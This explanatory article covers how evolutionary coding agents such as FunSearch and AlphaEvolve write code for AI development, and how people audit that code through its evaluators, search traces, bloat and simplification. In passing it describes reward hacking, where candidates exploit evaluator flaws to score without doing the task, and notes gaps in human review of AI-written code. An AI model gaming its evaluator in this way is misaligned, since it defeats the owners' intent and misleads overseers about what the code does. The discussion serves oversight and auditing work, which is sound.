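# Auditing algorithms that language models and evolutionary search write for AI development

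## What is an evolved heuristic, and what would it mean to audit one?

An evolved heuristic is a decision rule or algorithm produced by an automatic search that changes programs, scores each version and builds on the versions that score well. The result is the best program the search tried, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, began developing the older form of the technique, genetic programming, in the late 1980s. It makes random changes to small programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a large language model writes the changes instead. FunSearch's programs improved on the best known results for an open problem in mathematics.

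The newer systems are called evolutionary coding agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists their parts: a task description with an evaluator (code that runs each program and scores it), a stored population of candidate programs, one or more language models that write new versions, and a procedure that decides which earlier programs feed the next round. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google uses the system's output in data-centre scheduling and in training its own language models. Nobody can ask the author of an evolved line of code why the line is there, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to find out another way.

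### The loop

A person starts the search by supplying a baseline program and an evaluator. The baseline can be the program now in production or something much simpler. AlphaEvolve, for example, accepts one-line functions that return a constant, as long as the program runs. Comments in the file mark the blocks the system may change. The code outside them stays fixed and calls the code inside them.

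Each round begins with a choice of parents. The system draws a program from the population, usually with a few others to serve as inspiration, and the draw favours high scores without always taking the highest. FunSearch first groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then picks group i with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's overall score and T is a "temperature". A low T makes the search pick the best group nearly every time; a high T spreads the choice. Within the group, shorter programs have better odds.

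The system then assembles a prompt from the parent, the other programs and their scores, and the language model replies with an edit that specifies a stretch of existing code and the text to replace it. Applying the edit gives a new candidate, which the evaluator runs. FunSearch discards candidates that exceed their time or memory limits or return invalid output. AlphaEvolve can test a candidate on small, easy cases first and move it to harder ones only if it does well, which matters when a full evaluation takes on the order of 100 compute-hours. A surviving candidate joins the population with its score, and a later round may draw it as a parent.

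The population usually consists of several "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of its islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. A FunSearch result took about a million samples from the language model, while AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models, needs thousands. Newer systems put more work into each candidate. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model keeps up one long conversation and can run up to ten experiments before it submits a program for scoring. A run on the paper's scheduling task scores only 90 submissions.

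### Two rounds with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. One machine has to run four jobs, one after another, starting at hour 0. Job A takes 2 hours and is due at hour 20. Job B takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, job C takes 9 and is due at hour 10, and job D takes 3 and is due at hour 11. The evaluator adds up how many hours late each job finishes, and the score is the negative of that total. The baseline rule runs the shortest job first. Peng and colleagues start from the same rule in their search for one to run a simulated workshop with ten machines.

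The baseline runs A, D, B, C. Job B finishes 5 hours late and job C 8 hours late, for a total of 13.

In round one the population holds only the baseline, so the baseline is the parent. The language model receives the baseline's code and score, and proposes sorting by due date instead of length. The evaluator runs the new rule and counts 8 late hours, and the rule joins the population.

In round two the search has two programs to choose from, with scores of −13 and −8. With T set to 5, the formula above gives the due-date rule a 73% chance of being picked. Suppose the search picks it. The prompt then shows the due-date rule as the parent and the baseline as inspiration, and the model combines them into a rule that sorts jobs by due date plus length. Under this rule, only job C is late, by 6 hours.

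| Rule (lowest value runs first) | Order | Late jobs | Total hours late | Longest single delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (baseline) | A, D, B, C | B by 5, C by 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Due date | B, C, D, A | C by 3, D by 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Due date + length | B, D, C, A | C by 6 | 6 | 6 |

The winner's lineage is the chain from the baseline through the due-date rule to the combined rule. No one argued that adding a due date to a length makes sense, but the sum happened to sort four jobs well.

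### Genetic programming and program synthesis

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, describes the classic method. The user lists the ingredients a program may contain, such as input variables, constants and arithmetic operations. The computer randomly assembles these into a first population of syntax trees (branching diagrams of an expression). Crossover then swaps randomly chosen branches between two parents, and mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. A mutation of the due-date rule might produce "due date + (length − length)", in which the added branch does nothing. Genetic programmers call such dead code an intron, and they use "bloat" for growth in size that brings no gain.

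Romera-Paredes and colleagues count their own method as genetic programming in a broad sense, with the language model doing the mutation and crossover. A model trained on human code tends to write code with human traits, and unlike in conventional genetic programming, nobody has to design a set of permitted mutations for each new problem. The model's changes also seem to be better. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports that, in a system that evolves equations, accuracy fell on both datasets when random branch replacement was used instead of the language model, though the test was small, with five runs on two simulated oscillators. However, *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model steers programs toward forms common in its training data, and so narrows the search without anyone noticing. Code in a familiar style is easier for an auditor to read, but probably also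 easier to approve without careful checking.

Program synthesis is the wider field, which Gulwani, Polozov and Singh define in *Program Synthesis* as automatically finding a program that does what the user wants, as expressed in a specification. The specification might be a logical formula, a slower program that already gives the right answers, or a list of example inputs and outputs. Evolutionary coding agents synthesize programs under that definition, but from an unusually weak specification, a score. Given a formula, a synthesizer can sometimes show that its program meets the formula on every input, and stop. A score provides no such stopping point, so the search typically continues until the budget runs out. Koza and Poli call the fitness measure, their term for the score, the primary means of telling the system what the problem requires. The specification therefore omits anything the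 owners want but the evaluator doesn't measure.

### Four questions

An auditor of evolved code has to answer four questions: whether the code does what its owners intended, whether it works on new inputs, what loss or damage it could cause at worst, and whether someone can maintain it. The toy rule is simple, but it has problems on all four.

The first question is whether the rule does what its owners intended. The evaluator counted only total hours late, so the longest delay did not affect the search. The combined rule has the lowest total. But if the owners mostly wanted to spare any one customer a long wait, the due-date rule was better, because its longest delay is 5 hours and the combined rule's is 6.

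The combined rule can also fail on new inputs. If a 6-hour job is due at hour 6 and a 1-hour job is due at hour 10, the rule gives them values of 12 and 11, so the short job goes first and the long one finishes an hour late. The due-date rule would have finished both on time. A held-out test, one that played no part in the search, can catch such failures, but only for the kinds of input it includes. Peng and colleagues tested their scheduling rules on new random job arrivals in the same five workshop scenarios, and they state that this leaves new scenarios untested.

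A rule's worst case depends on the system around it. Here, anyone who can enter an early due date can jump the queue, and an average score over honest inputs does not reveal this. Surrounding code can also limit the damage. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's scheduler ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking may waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine too small for it.

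Suppose that, during later maintenance, an engineer records job lengths in minutes but leaves due dates in hours. The combined rule still runs without an error, but the lengths now outweigh the due dates, so the order returns to A, D, B, C and the total lateness returns to 13 hours. An engineer who knew why the rule adds the two quantities would have predicted this.

Novikov and colleagues preferred evolved code for the scheduler to a policy learned by deep reinforcement learning, citing better performance as well as maintenance advantages such as interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. Those maintenance advantages are relative to a neural network, which is a low standard. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) rates algorithms of this type "medium" for auditability, above answers straight from a language model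 and below having the model write a formal mathematical problem for a conventional solver. It lists the formal guarantees for evolved algorithms as "none".

### What an auditor can inspect

There are three things to look at: the final program, the evaluator and the search trace.

The obvious place to start is the final program, which is normally available to anyone who runs the code. Reading it can show what the code does but rarely explains why a constant is 0.2 and not 0.3. In some projects, people keep the program's output rather than the program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs that each had a fixed time to find a good mathematical object. They report that the evolved programs are hard to interpret, but the objects are well defined and can be studied. When people can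 check the output on its own, they don't need to read the program that found it.

The evaluator is the closest thing to a written statement of intent, and an auditor reads it largely to find what it omits. In a search for large graphs with a given property, the evaluator can be a few lines of code that run the candidate, check the property and return the graph's size. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026) instead combines build checks, unit tests, performance measurements, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and a review by a language model. An evaluator with more parts has more places for a flaw that lets a candidate gain points without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Peran and colleagues want researchers to treat evaluators as reproducible artifacts in their own right. They point out that outsiders cannot reproduce AlphaEvolve's production results because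 the infrastructure is proprietary.

Pelleriti and colleagues define the search trace as the full record of a run: every program and score, the feedback from execution, the links from parent to child, the prompts and the choice of model. They want it because a final score doesn't show whether a gain came from a new algorithm, retuned constants, a recombination of ideas already in the model, or overfitting, where a program does well on the cases used for selection and worse on others. For the toy rule, the trace would show that the search preferred "due date + length" because it saved two hours on a single list of four jobs, which can't be seen from the rule itself. The trace of a single real run can hold hundreds of different programs, and some tools now try to keep the record short enough to review. Heidelberg University's *Agentic Algorithm Engineering (AAE)* produces one patch for each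 accepted change and checks correctness after every change.

### Four kinds of evolved code

How far an auditor gets with these materials depends heavily on what the code is for.

Kernels are low-level numerical routines, such as the matrix multiplications inside a language model. They are the most favourable case for auditing because an existing program already computes the right answer, and the evolved version has to match it, up to rounding, in less time. When Novikov and colleagues evolved compiler-generated code for attention, a core operation of language models, they compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

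A scheduler decides which job runs where or when. Many schedules are acceptable and usually nobody knows the best one, so an auditor has no reference answer to compare against. Instead, the auditor can check invariants, which are conditions that must hold on every run, such as never exceeding a machine's memory, and measure an objective, such as wasted capacity. The case studies in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) include ordering database transactions, placing a language model's specialized sub-networks, and using cheap, interruptible cloud machines for work with a deadline. For the cloud machines, the deadline is the invariant and the money saved is the objective. Any violation of an invariant is a fault, but performance on the objective is a matter of degree and depends on which workload someone measured.

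Training algorithms are harder to audit because their effects show only in a trained model. In one illustration of how AlphaEvolve works, the language model proposes increasing an image classifier's network blocks from three to six and replacing the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) with a variant that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. A programmer can quickly read that edit and follow every line. But the programmer cannot tell whether the classifier improves, or what it gets worse at, without training it and taking measurements, which cover only what someone thought to measure.

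Research code produces conclusions, such as a fitted equation or a mathematical construction. Some conclusions are easy to check without the code. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and anyone can confirm it by working through the algebra. Equations fitted to data are harder to check, because a formula can fit the measurements closely and still have the wrong form. Peng and colleagues could test for this on twelve problems whose true equations they already had, by counting how often the search recovered the right structure. A scientist who evolves an equation for a system that nobody yet understands has no true equation to compare it with.

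## Which parts of AI development do these systems already write, and who checks the result?

Evolutionary coding agents have written code for most levels of AI development, from the circuits in a chip to the programs that run a finished model. Most of the public examples come from AlphaEvolve. The four best documented are in the white paper that Novikov and colleagues published in May 2025.

| Evolved code | What the evaluator measured | Reported gain | Reported check |
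|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that places jobs in Google's data centres | Performance in a simulator fed with past workloads | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | Held-out recent workloads, then measurements across the fleet |
| Rule that divides up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | Running time on real chips | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Held-out matrix shapes |
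| Compiler-generated attention code for serving a model | Running time, with outputs compared to the original's | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Experts confirmed correctness on all possible inputs |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Chip area and power use | Unnecessary bits removed, no figure given | Functional verification and validation by chip designers |

Google put both rules into production and integrated the circuit change into an upcoming chip. The white paper reports a speedup for the attention code but no deployment.

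### The scheduling rule

Borg, Google's scheduler, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can take no more jobs even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call that idle capacity "stranded". AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the function that ranks machines for each incoming job, starting from the one already in production. The result fits in seven lines. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, then

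score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, among other objectives.

The first two terms give higher scores to machines with more free capacity. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more as the gap between them grows, so they lower the score of a machine that the job would leave short of one resource but not the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine X has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, and machine Y has 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free. The job would take half of each resource on X, for a score of −3, and 20% of the cores and 80% of the memory on Y, for a score of −5.25. Borg would choose X. On Y, the job would leave 16 cores but only 2 gigabytes of memory, so most of those cores would probably stay idle.

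Instead of this formula, Google could have used a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning to pick the machine. Novikov and colleagues call the maintenance advantages of readable code essential for a mission-critical system. With the formula, an engineer who wants to know why a job went to X can work out both scores on paper. If memory became scarcer, someone could put more weight on m and know in advance which way placements would shift. Engineers can also use the algebra to work out some untested cases. For example, doubling c and m together leaves the last two terms unchanged. With a neural network, they would mostly have to run the policy to find out how it treats an unusual job. The formula was also simple to deploy, because Google only had to replace one small function with another.

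This is a good argument for a seven-line rule, but it gets weaker as programs grow, and AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines. To discourage long programs, owners can have a language model grade candidates on a quality such as simplicity, then add the grade to the score or reject candidates that fail. Even the short rule could mislead a quick reader. The published code calls c and m "residuals", which suggests that they measure what would be left over, but they measure what the job would take. As printed, the code would also divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, unless the surrounding code rules such jobs out. The white paper reports that the rule beat the learned policy but gives no results for the policy, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

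Google's documented checks on the rule were all measurements. The team tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, rolled it out to the whole fleet, and found that the gain matched the simulator's prediction. The rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, according to the announcement from Novikov and colleagues. Neither document mentions a code review by engineers, though Google may well have done one, since the rule takes only minutes to read.

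### Kernels and circuits

The Gemini search evolved only the rule for dividing the kernel's work, not its arithmetic. A chip cannot multiply two very large matrices in one go, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and any other operations built into the same kernel. Google collected shapes from the kernel's real users, used half for the search and kept half for testing. Every tiling computes the same product mathematically, so Novikov and colleagues treat correctness as guaranteed. However, a different tile size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Making the kernel 23% faster shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the kernel takes up only about 5% of training time.

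The attention code would have been much harder to review because AlphaEvolve edited a compiler's intermediate representation, which engineers use for debugging and do not normally edit by hand. The white paper's strongest claim of human review is that experts confirmed the final version, but Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the experts read the code, proved it equivalent to the original, or both. The work covered only one configuration of one model.

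For the TPU circuit, AlphaEvolve worked in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, and found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The new circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly, and TPU designers validated the change. The white paper does not name the verification methods. Conventional design tools later in the process independently found the same improvement, which is reassuring about correctness but also means Google would probably have made the change without AlphaEvolve.

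### The 2026 list

In a post of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. In two days it found better cache replacement policies, which decide what data to drop from fast memory. This task had previously taken people months. It also refined the rules that Spanner, Google's distributed database, uses to merge stored files, which reduced the ratio of data written to data requested by 20%. Finally, it provided ideas for compiler rules that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%.

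The post also credits AlphaEvolve with progress on work closer to the models themselves, including neural-network building blocks, synthetic data generation and safety mitigations for frontier models, but does not describe any of it. An auditor would probably want to know more about these uses than about the database, because a flaw in training data or in a safety mitigation could change how a model behaves while every system keeps running normally.

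The post reports gains but says almost nothing about review. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the silicon of the next TPUs. Dean may mean the 2025 change, which the white paper called simple, or a later one. Google verified the 2025 change, and readers wouldn't expect a verification record in a promotional post. The omission is therefore not evidence that Google skipped a check, but it leaves outsiders with no record to assess.

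### Customers outside Google

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes a four-step process: define the problem and supply a baseline program, write a scoring function, run the search, and deploy the result directly in production. The process has no human review step, so a customer has to either put every requirement into the scoring function, for which Google offers separate guidance, or catch problems through its own release process.

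The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest training pipelines. In a statement on Google's site, Klarna's engineers say that the system explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. They report that throughput doubled and the model's quality improved because of "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". The trade publication InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated runs of the pipeline still give exactly the same result, bit for bit, as financial regulation requires.

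Reproducibility lets an auditor rerun the training and confirm which code produced the model, but this only compares the new pipeline with itself. If the architecture changed and quality improved, the new model differs from the old one and may make different mistakes. Klarna does not say in its statement how it looked for such differences, or whether anyone read the winning program.

Other customers say more about checking. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its code editor by 15 to 20%, and its director of engineering says that engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. The quantum-computing company qBraid says its staff could "read, verify, and understand" the result. Oak Ridge National Laboratory evolves kernels on its Frontier supercomputer, where the evaluator compiles and runs each candidate and tests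 it against rules for numerical accuracy.

Schrödinger, which makes scientific software, reports a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. According to Google Cloud, the search worked on two routines, one that lists each atom's neighbours and one that calculates long-range forces. Each new routine should give the same answers as the existing version, so a reviewer could check it by comparing the two. A reviewer could not check Klarna's rewritten architecture this way. All these accounts come from satisfied customers whom Google chose to feature, so they are unlikely to include failed deployments.

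### Programs that change how a model runs

Evolved code can also change a model's output after training. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a stack of blocks, and a "loop" sends the input through some of those blocks more than once. In *Evolving Loop Programs* (November 2026), a language model writes programs that specify which blocks repeat, how each pass updates the result, and when to reuse earlier work. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike with Lion and DiscoPOP, two machine-discovered training algorithms that determine how the weights change.

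The image searches tried 80 candidates over nine rounds. The evaluator scored them on speed and on two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, that test how well an image matches its prompt. For one image model, the chosen program raised the GenEval score from 38.6 to 44.4 and the DPG-Bench score from 70.9 to 75.0 while using about a fifth of the computation. A separate search for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, raised its accuracy on 4,145 questions from 63.8% to 65.5%. The searches for the two models took 3.4 to 7.2 hours, and a single graphics card ran the candidates.

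The full image benchmarks include prompts that the search had used, so the researchers do not count those results as independent confirmation. On 1,298 prompts that they set aside, a program for another image model scored 1.3 points higher on GenEval and 1.1 higher on DPG-Bench than a version that kept only its timing changes, which suggests that the rest of the evolved code contributes something. An experiment with a third model tested the effect of leaving a benchmark out of the evaluator. A search that aimed only at DPG-Bench produced the best score on it, but scored nearly 5 points lower on GenEval than a search that counted both.

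The researchers freeze each selected program before use, so the language model cannot edit it afterwards. They state that they "reviewed, edited, or approved" the tool-generated work on their code. The statement covers the whole project and does not single out the evolved programs, and approving code can mean much less than reading it line by line. The review matters because a loop program changes a model's output without changing its weights, so a safety test of the model with its standard program would not cover the looped version.

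### What the labs disclose

The labs' figures on AI-written code cover all kinds of code, most of which probably comes from ordinary coding agents rather than evolutionary search. They give some idea of how much human attention is available for checking.

Anthropic has published the most about its review process. Its *When AI builds itself* states that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, directing and reviewing it instead of typing it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

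Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck but does not say what share of changes a person reads. Outside accounts differ. Der Spiegel (2026) writes that the company's developers must check the code line by line because the AI too often invents things that do not work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes code that merges either after step-by-step human review or nearly autonomously. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the codebase.

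Anthropic also runs a test that resembles an evolutionary search. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, then repeatedly rewrites, runs and times it. The result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

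In a separate project, Claude agents designed their own experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Google makes the most direct statement about human review. It says AI now generates 75% of its new code and human developers then review it, according to Human Progress, which quotes the news site The Decoder. The share was 25% in October 2024. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and continued human involvement as parts of the work become automated.

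A person can be involved in a change without reviewing it, for example by setting its goal but not reading the code. Google's findings may also soon be out of date. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

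In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models were writing or co-writing a share of its code similar to Anthropic's 80%, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. His figure doesn't show whether people review much or little of that code.

The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026 describes a similar division of work across the industry. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. People can judge a result without reading its code when the result is easy to check on its own, but this is often not the case for a training pipeline or a loop program.

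A survey of the wider software industry suggests that many engineers are unsure how well they understand AI-generated code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on the survey, which covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe and was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organizations use coding agents to review the agents' own output, and 14% had clear review standards that they applied consistently. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones.

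## Can people understand evolved code by reading it?

People can usually understand a short evolved program by reading it, but evolved programs tend to grow as the search continues, which genetic programmers did not expect. Timmis, Amos and colleagues recall in *Going Back to our Roots* that early programs grew almost without limit unless researchers restricted them, and that most of the growth came from code that had no effect. In 2005, when they wrote, useful genetic programming was still limited to programs comparable to 50 to 250 lines of code. Much of the field's experience therefore comes from programs that are small compared with AlphaEvolve's.

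### Why programs grow

When crossover replaces a branch of working code, the program usually gets worse. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) attributes to Andrew Singleton the theory that introns protect working code because crossover can change them without doing harm. Suppose a program has 10 working nodes (a node is one operation or input) and 10 intron nodes. A random swap hits working code half the time. With 190 intron nodes, it would hit working code only 5% of the time. The longer program performs no better, but its children are much more likely to keep its score, so it leaves more successful descendants.

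*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews another explanation for bloat, which does not depend on protection. There are far more long ways than short ways to write a program with a given behaviour. For example, x, x + 0 and x + (y − y) all compute the same thing, and the series could continue forever. Once a search stops finding improvements, most of the equally good programs it comes across are longer versions of what it already has. This should apply to any search in which programs can change length. *Digital Ecosystems* (2011) also describes bloat as inherent in such searches and not specific to genetic programming.

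Langdon's own experiment kept a search running long after it had succeeded. The programs had to imitate a multiplexer, a circuit in which two inputs select which of four others to copy to the output. Six inputs allow only 64 cases, so the evaluator could try them all. The 500 programs kept getting longer even after they all had perfect scores. In generation 400, a typical program had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. By generation 4,000, the largest program had 328,723 instructions, but the working code of all the perfect programs fitted into 721 positions around the root of the program tree.

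Most of the working code's stability came from branches that returned the same value in all 64 cases and usually still did after crossover changed something inside them. These branches were not introns, because Langdon counted code as an intron only if no change to it could affect the output.

Growth also had a rough limit. Once programs were so large that crossover almost never reached the working code, nearly all children scored the same and selection stopped favouring long programs. Langdon put the limit near the population size multiplied by the size of the working code, or about 250,000 instructions (500 × 497). For populations of 50, the same formula gives about 25,000. In ten runs of 100,000 generations, the average program size was typically about 42,500 instructions, although the largest program passed 100 million before sizes fell again.

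A patient engineer could read the 111 instructions that matter, though nobody could read all 250,000. Langdon could identify those 111 with certainty because the 64 test cases covered every possible input. A data-centre scheduler will receive inputs that no test included, so showing that a piece of its code never matters is much harder.

### Keeping programs short during the search

The simplest remedy for bloat is a size penalty. If each node subtracts 0.01 points from a program's score, a program with 200 extra nodes has to score more than 2 points higher before the penalty to win. A depth limit rejects any tree with too many levels. A grammar restricts the search to certain forms, such as weighted sums of named quantities, so every candidate has a shape an engineer will recognise.

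Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) warn in *EvoSpeak* that strictly limiting program size can reduce performance, because it may make the programs less varied or discard pieces that would have become useful later. But a loose limit may not make programs readable, since their limit of eight levels still allows more than a hundred operations. Evolutionary coding agents have similar ways to limit size, such as FunSearch's preference for shorter programs as parents.

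### Simplifying a finished program

Simplifying a program after the search has ended avoids this trade-off. The researchers who discovered the Lion training algorithm, for instance, simplified the raw evolved program before publishing it.

One method is ordinary algebra. Take the expression x + (y − y) * z:

1. y − y is 0, which leaves x + 0 * z.
2. 0 * z is 0, which leaves x + 0.
3. x + 0 is x.

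Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) write in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* that algebraic techniques cannot change a program's output on any input. This is true of real numbers, but most programs use floating-point arithmetic, which includes a value for infinity. A program can produce infinity by dividing by zero or computing a number too large to store. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the computer returns "not a number", or NaN, and any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. When y is infinite, the original expression returns NaN, while the simplified one returns x. An infinite z has the same effect, because zero times infinity is also undefined.

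If the expression ranked machines for a scheduler, the difference could decide where a job goes. Checking whether one score is higher than another returns false when either score is NaN, so a machine with a NaN score might never receive work. The owners probably want the simplified version. But an auditor who approves "x" while the original stays in production has approved a different program from the one that is running. The owners should either deploy the simplified version and retest it, including on infinite values, or establish that y and z will always be finite numbers.

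Other methods compare outputs instead of applying algebra. Banzhaf and Bakurov run a program on its training data and record what every branch returns. When two branches return the same values, allowing for rounding, they replace the larger branch with the smaller one. This can find redundancy across the program, for example when one branch computes 3 * x and another computes x + x + x. On five real-world prediction problems, the method made programs two to three times smaller on average. In about 1% of cases, the outputs differed slightly from the original program's because rounding errors had built up in large trees.

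Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried treating branches as equal when their outputs were close but not identical. This shrank programs to between a tenth and a twentieth of their size, but the best ones lost accuracy. In one example, the rougher versions were a single node, which is easy to read but of little use.

*Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) simplifies programs by trial and error. Its method removes one or two randomly chosen pieces of a program, or sometimes a set of brackets, and runs what is left. If every test case gives exactly the same error as before, the method keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change. It then tries another, typically for 10,000 steps in total. The method works well in Push, a language designed for evolving programs, because almost any sequence of Push instructions is a valid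 program. In most languages, deleting a random piece would often leave code that does not run.

### Do simplified programs work better on new inputs?

Helmuth and colleagues had noticed that some programs that failed on new inputs began to work after simplification. To find out how common this was, they took about 900 programs that genetic programming had evolved for 24 introductory computer science exercises. All the programs passed every training case. They simplified each program 100 times with each of five variants of the trial-and-error method, then tested the results on new cases. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

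| Original program | Simplified versions that passed all new cases | Simplified versions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all new cases | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed at least one | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Simplification raised the share of programs that passed all the new cases from 65% to 76%. It fixed about a third of the programs that had failed and broke about 1% of those that had passed. The risk of breakage was much higher for some programs. One solution to an exercise called Double Letters passed all the new cases before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 simplified versions produced by one variant of the method did.

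Most of the improvement came from programs that shrank to fewer than about 25 pieces. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that programs that stay large contain many ad hoc parts fitted to particular training cases. They recommend that users of their system always simplify evolved programs, but caution that the benefit may depend on the kind of problem and the programming language.

In the table, every simplified program behaved exactly like its original on the training cases, but about 13% got a different overall result on the new cases. Code that appears inactive may run only on inputs that the tests lacked. If none of the training cases included an empty list, for example, a branch that handles empty lists would look like an intron, and trial and error would delete it. An engineer who reads the program first might recognise the branch and keep it. It is therefore probably better to use automatic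 simplification to list suspected dead code than to let it delete code without review.

### Measuring readability

Size is a crude measure of how hard a program is to read. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to derive a better measure from people's answers to questions about formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas and surveyed students, university staff and social media users online. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

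Half the questions tested whether people could work out a formula's output. One asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is about −41. The other half tested whether people could tell how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it stays within bounds. The survey drew 334 respondents and 2,672 answers. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same features, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a simple equation to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

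readability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the formula's total size, n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and n₃ is the number of times such operations are nested directly inside one another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two to the size and one operation. Taking the sine of a variable lowers it by at least 4.1. By this measure, adding one sine makes a formula about as much harder to read as adding four or five terms.

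The equation accounts for roughly half of the variation in the answers, with a mean error of 26%, so it is too imprecise to rank similar formulas. For example, x + (y − y) * z scores 76.2 and x scores 78.9, a gap far smaller than the error. Google's scheduling rule scores about 74, which is consistent with the impression that it is easy to read. But names don't affect the score, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that calling c and m "residuals" might mislead someone. The equation is also based on small formulas without loops, branches or stored data, so it is of little use for judging a program of several hundred lines.

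Virgolin and colleagues then used the score as a second goal in genetic programming, alongside accuracy, and compared this with minimising size instead. On most of 13 datasets, the most accurate formulas made smaller errors on new data when the search used the readability score. These formulas were often longer but contained fewer sines, logarithms and similar operations. Virgolin and colleagues looked at examples and judged the formulas "arguably" easier to interpret, but didn't ask a new group of people to read them. A second survey would have been a useful check, because a search can raise a readability score in ways that don't help readers, as it can exploit any other evaluator.

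### A circuit that its diagram did not explain

Sometimes a system's behaviour depends on something its written description leaves out. A famous example is the circuit that Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It had 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones take a tenth of a millisecond or more to repeat.

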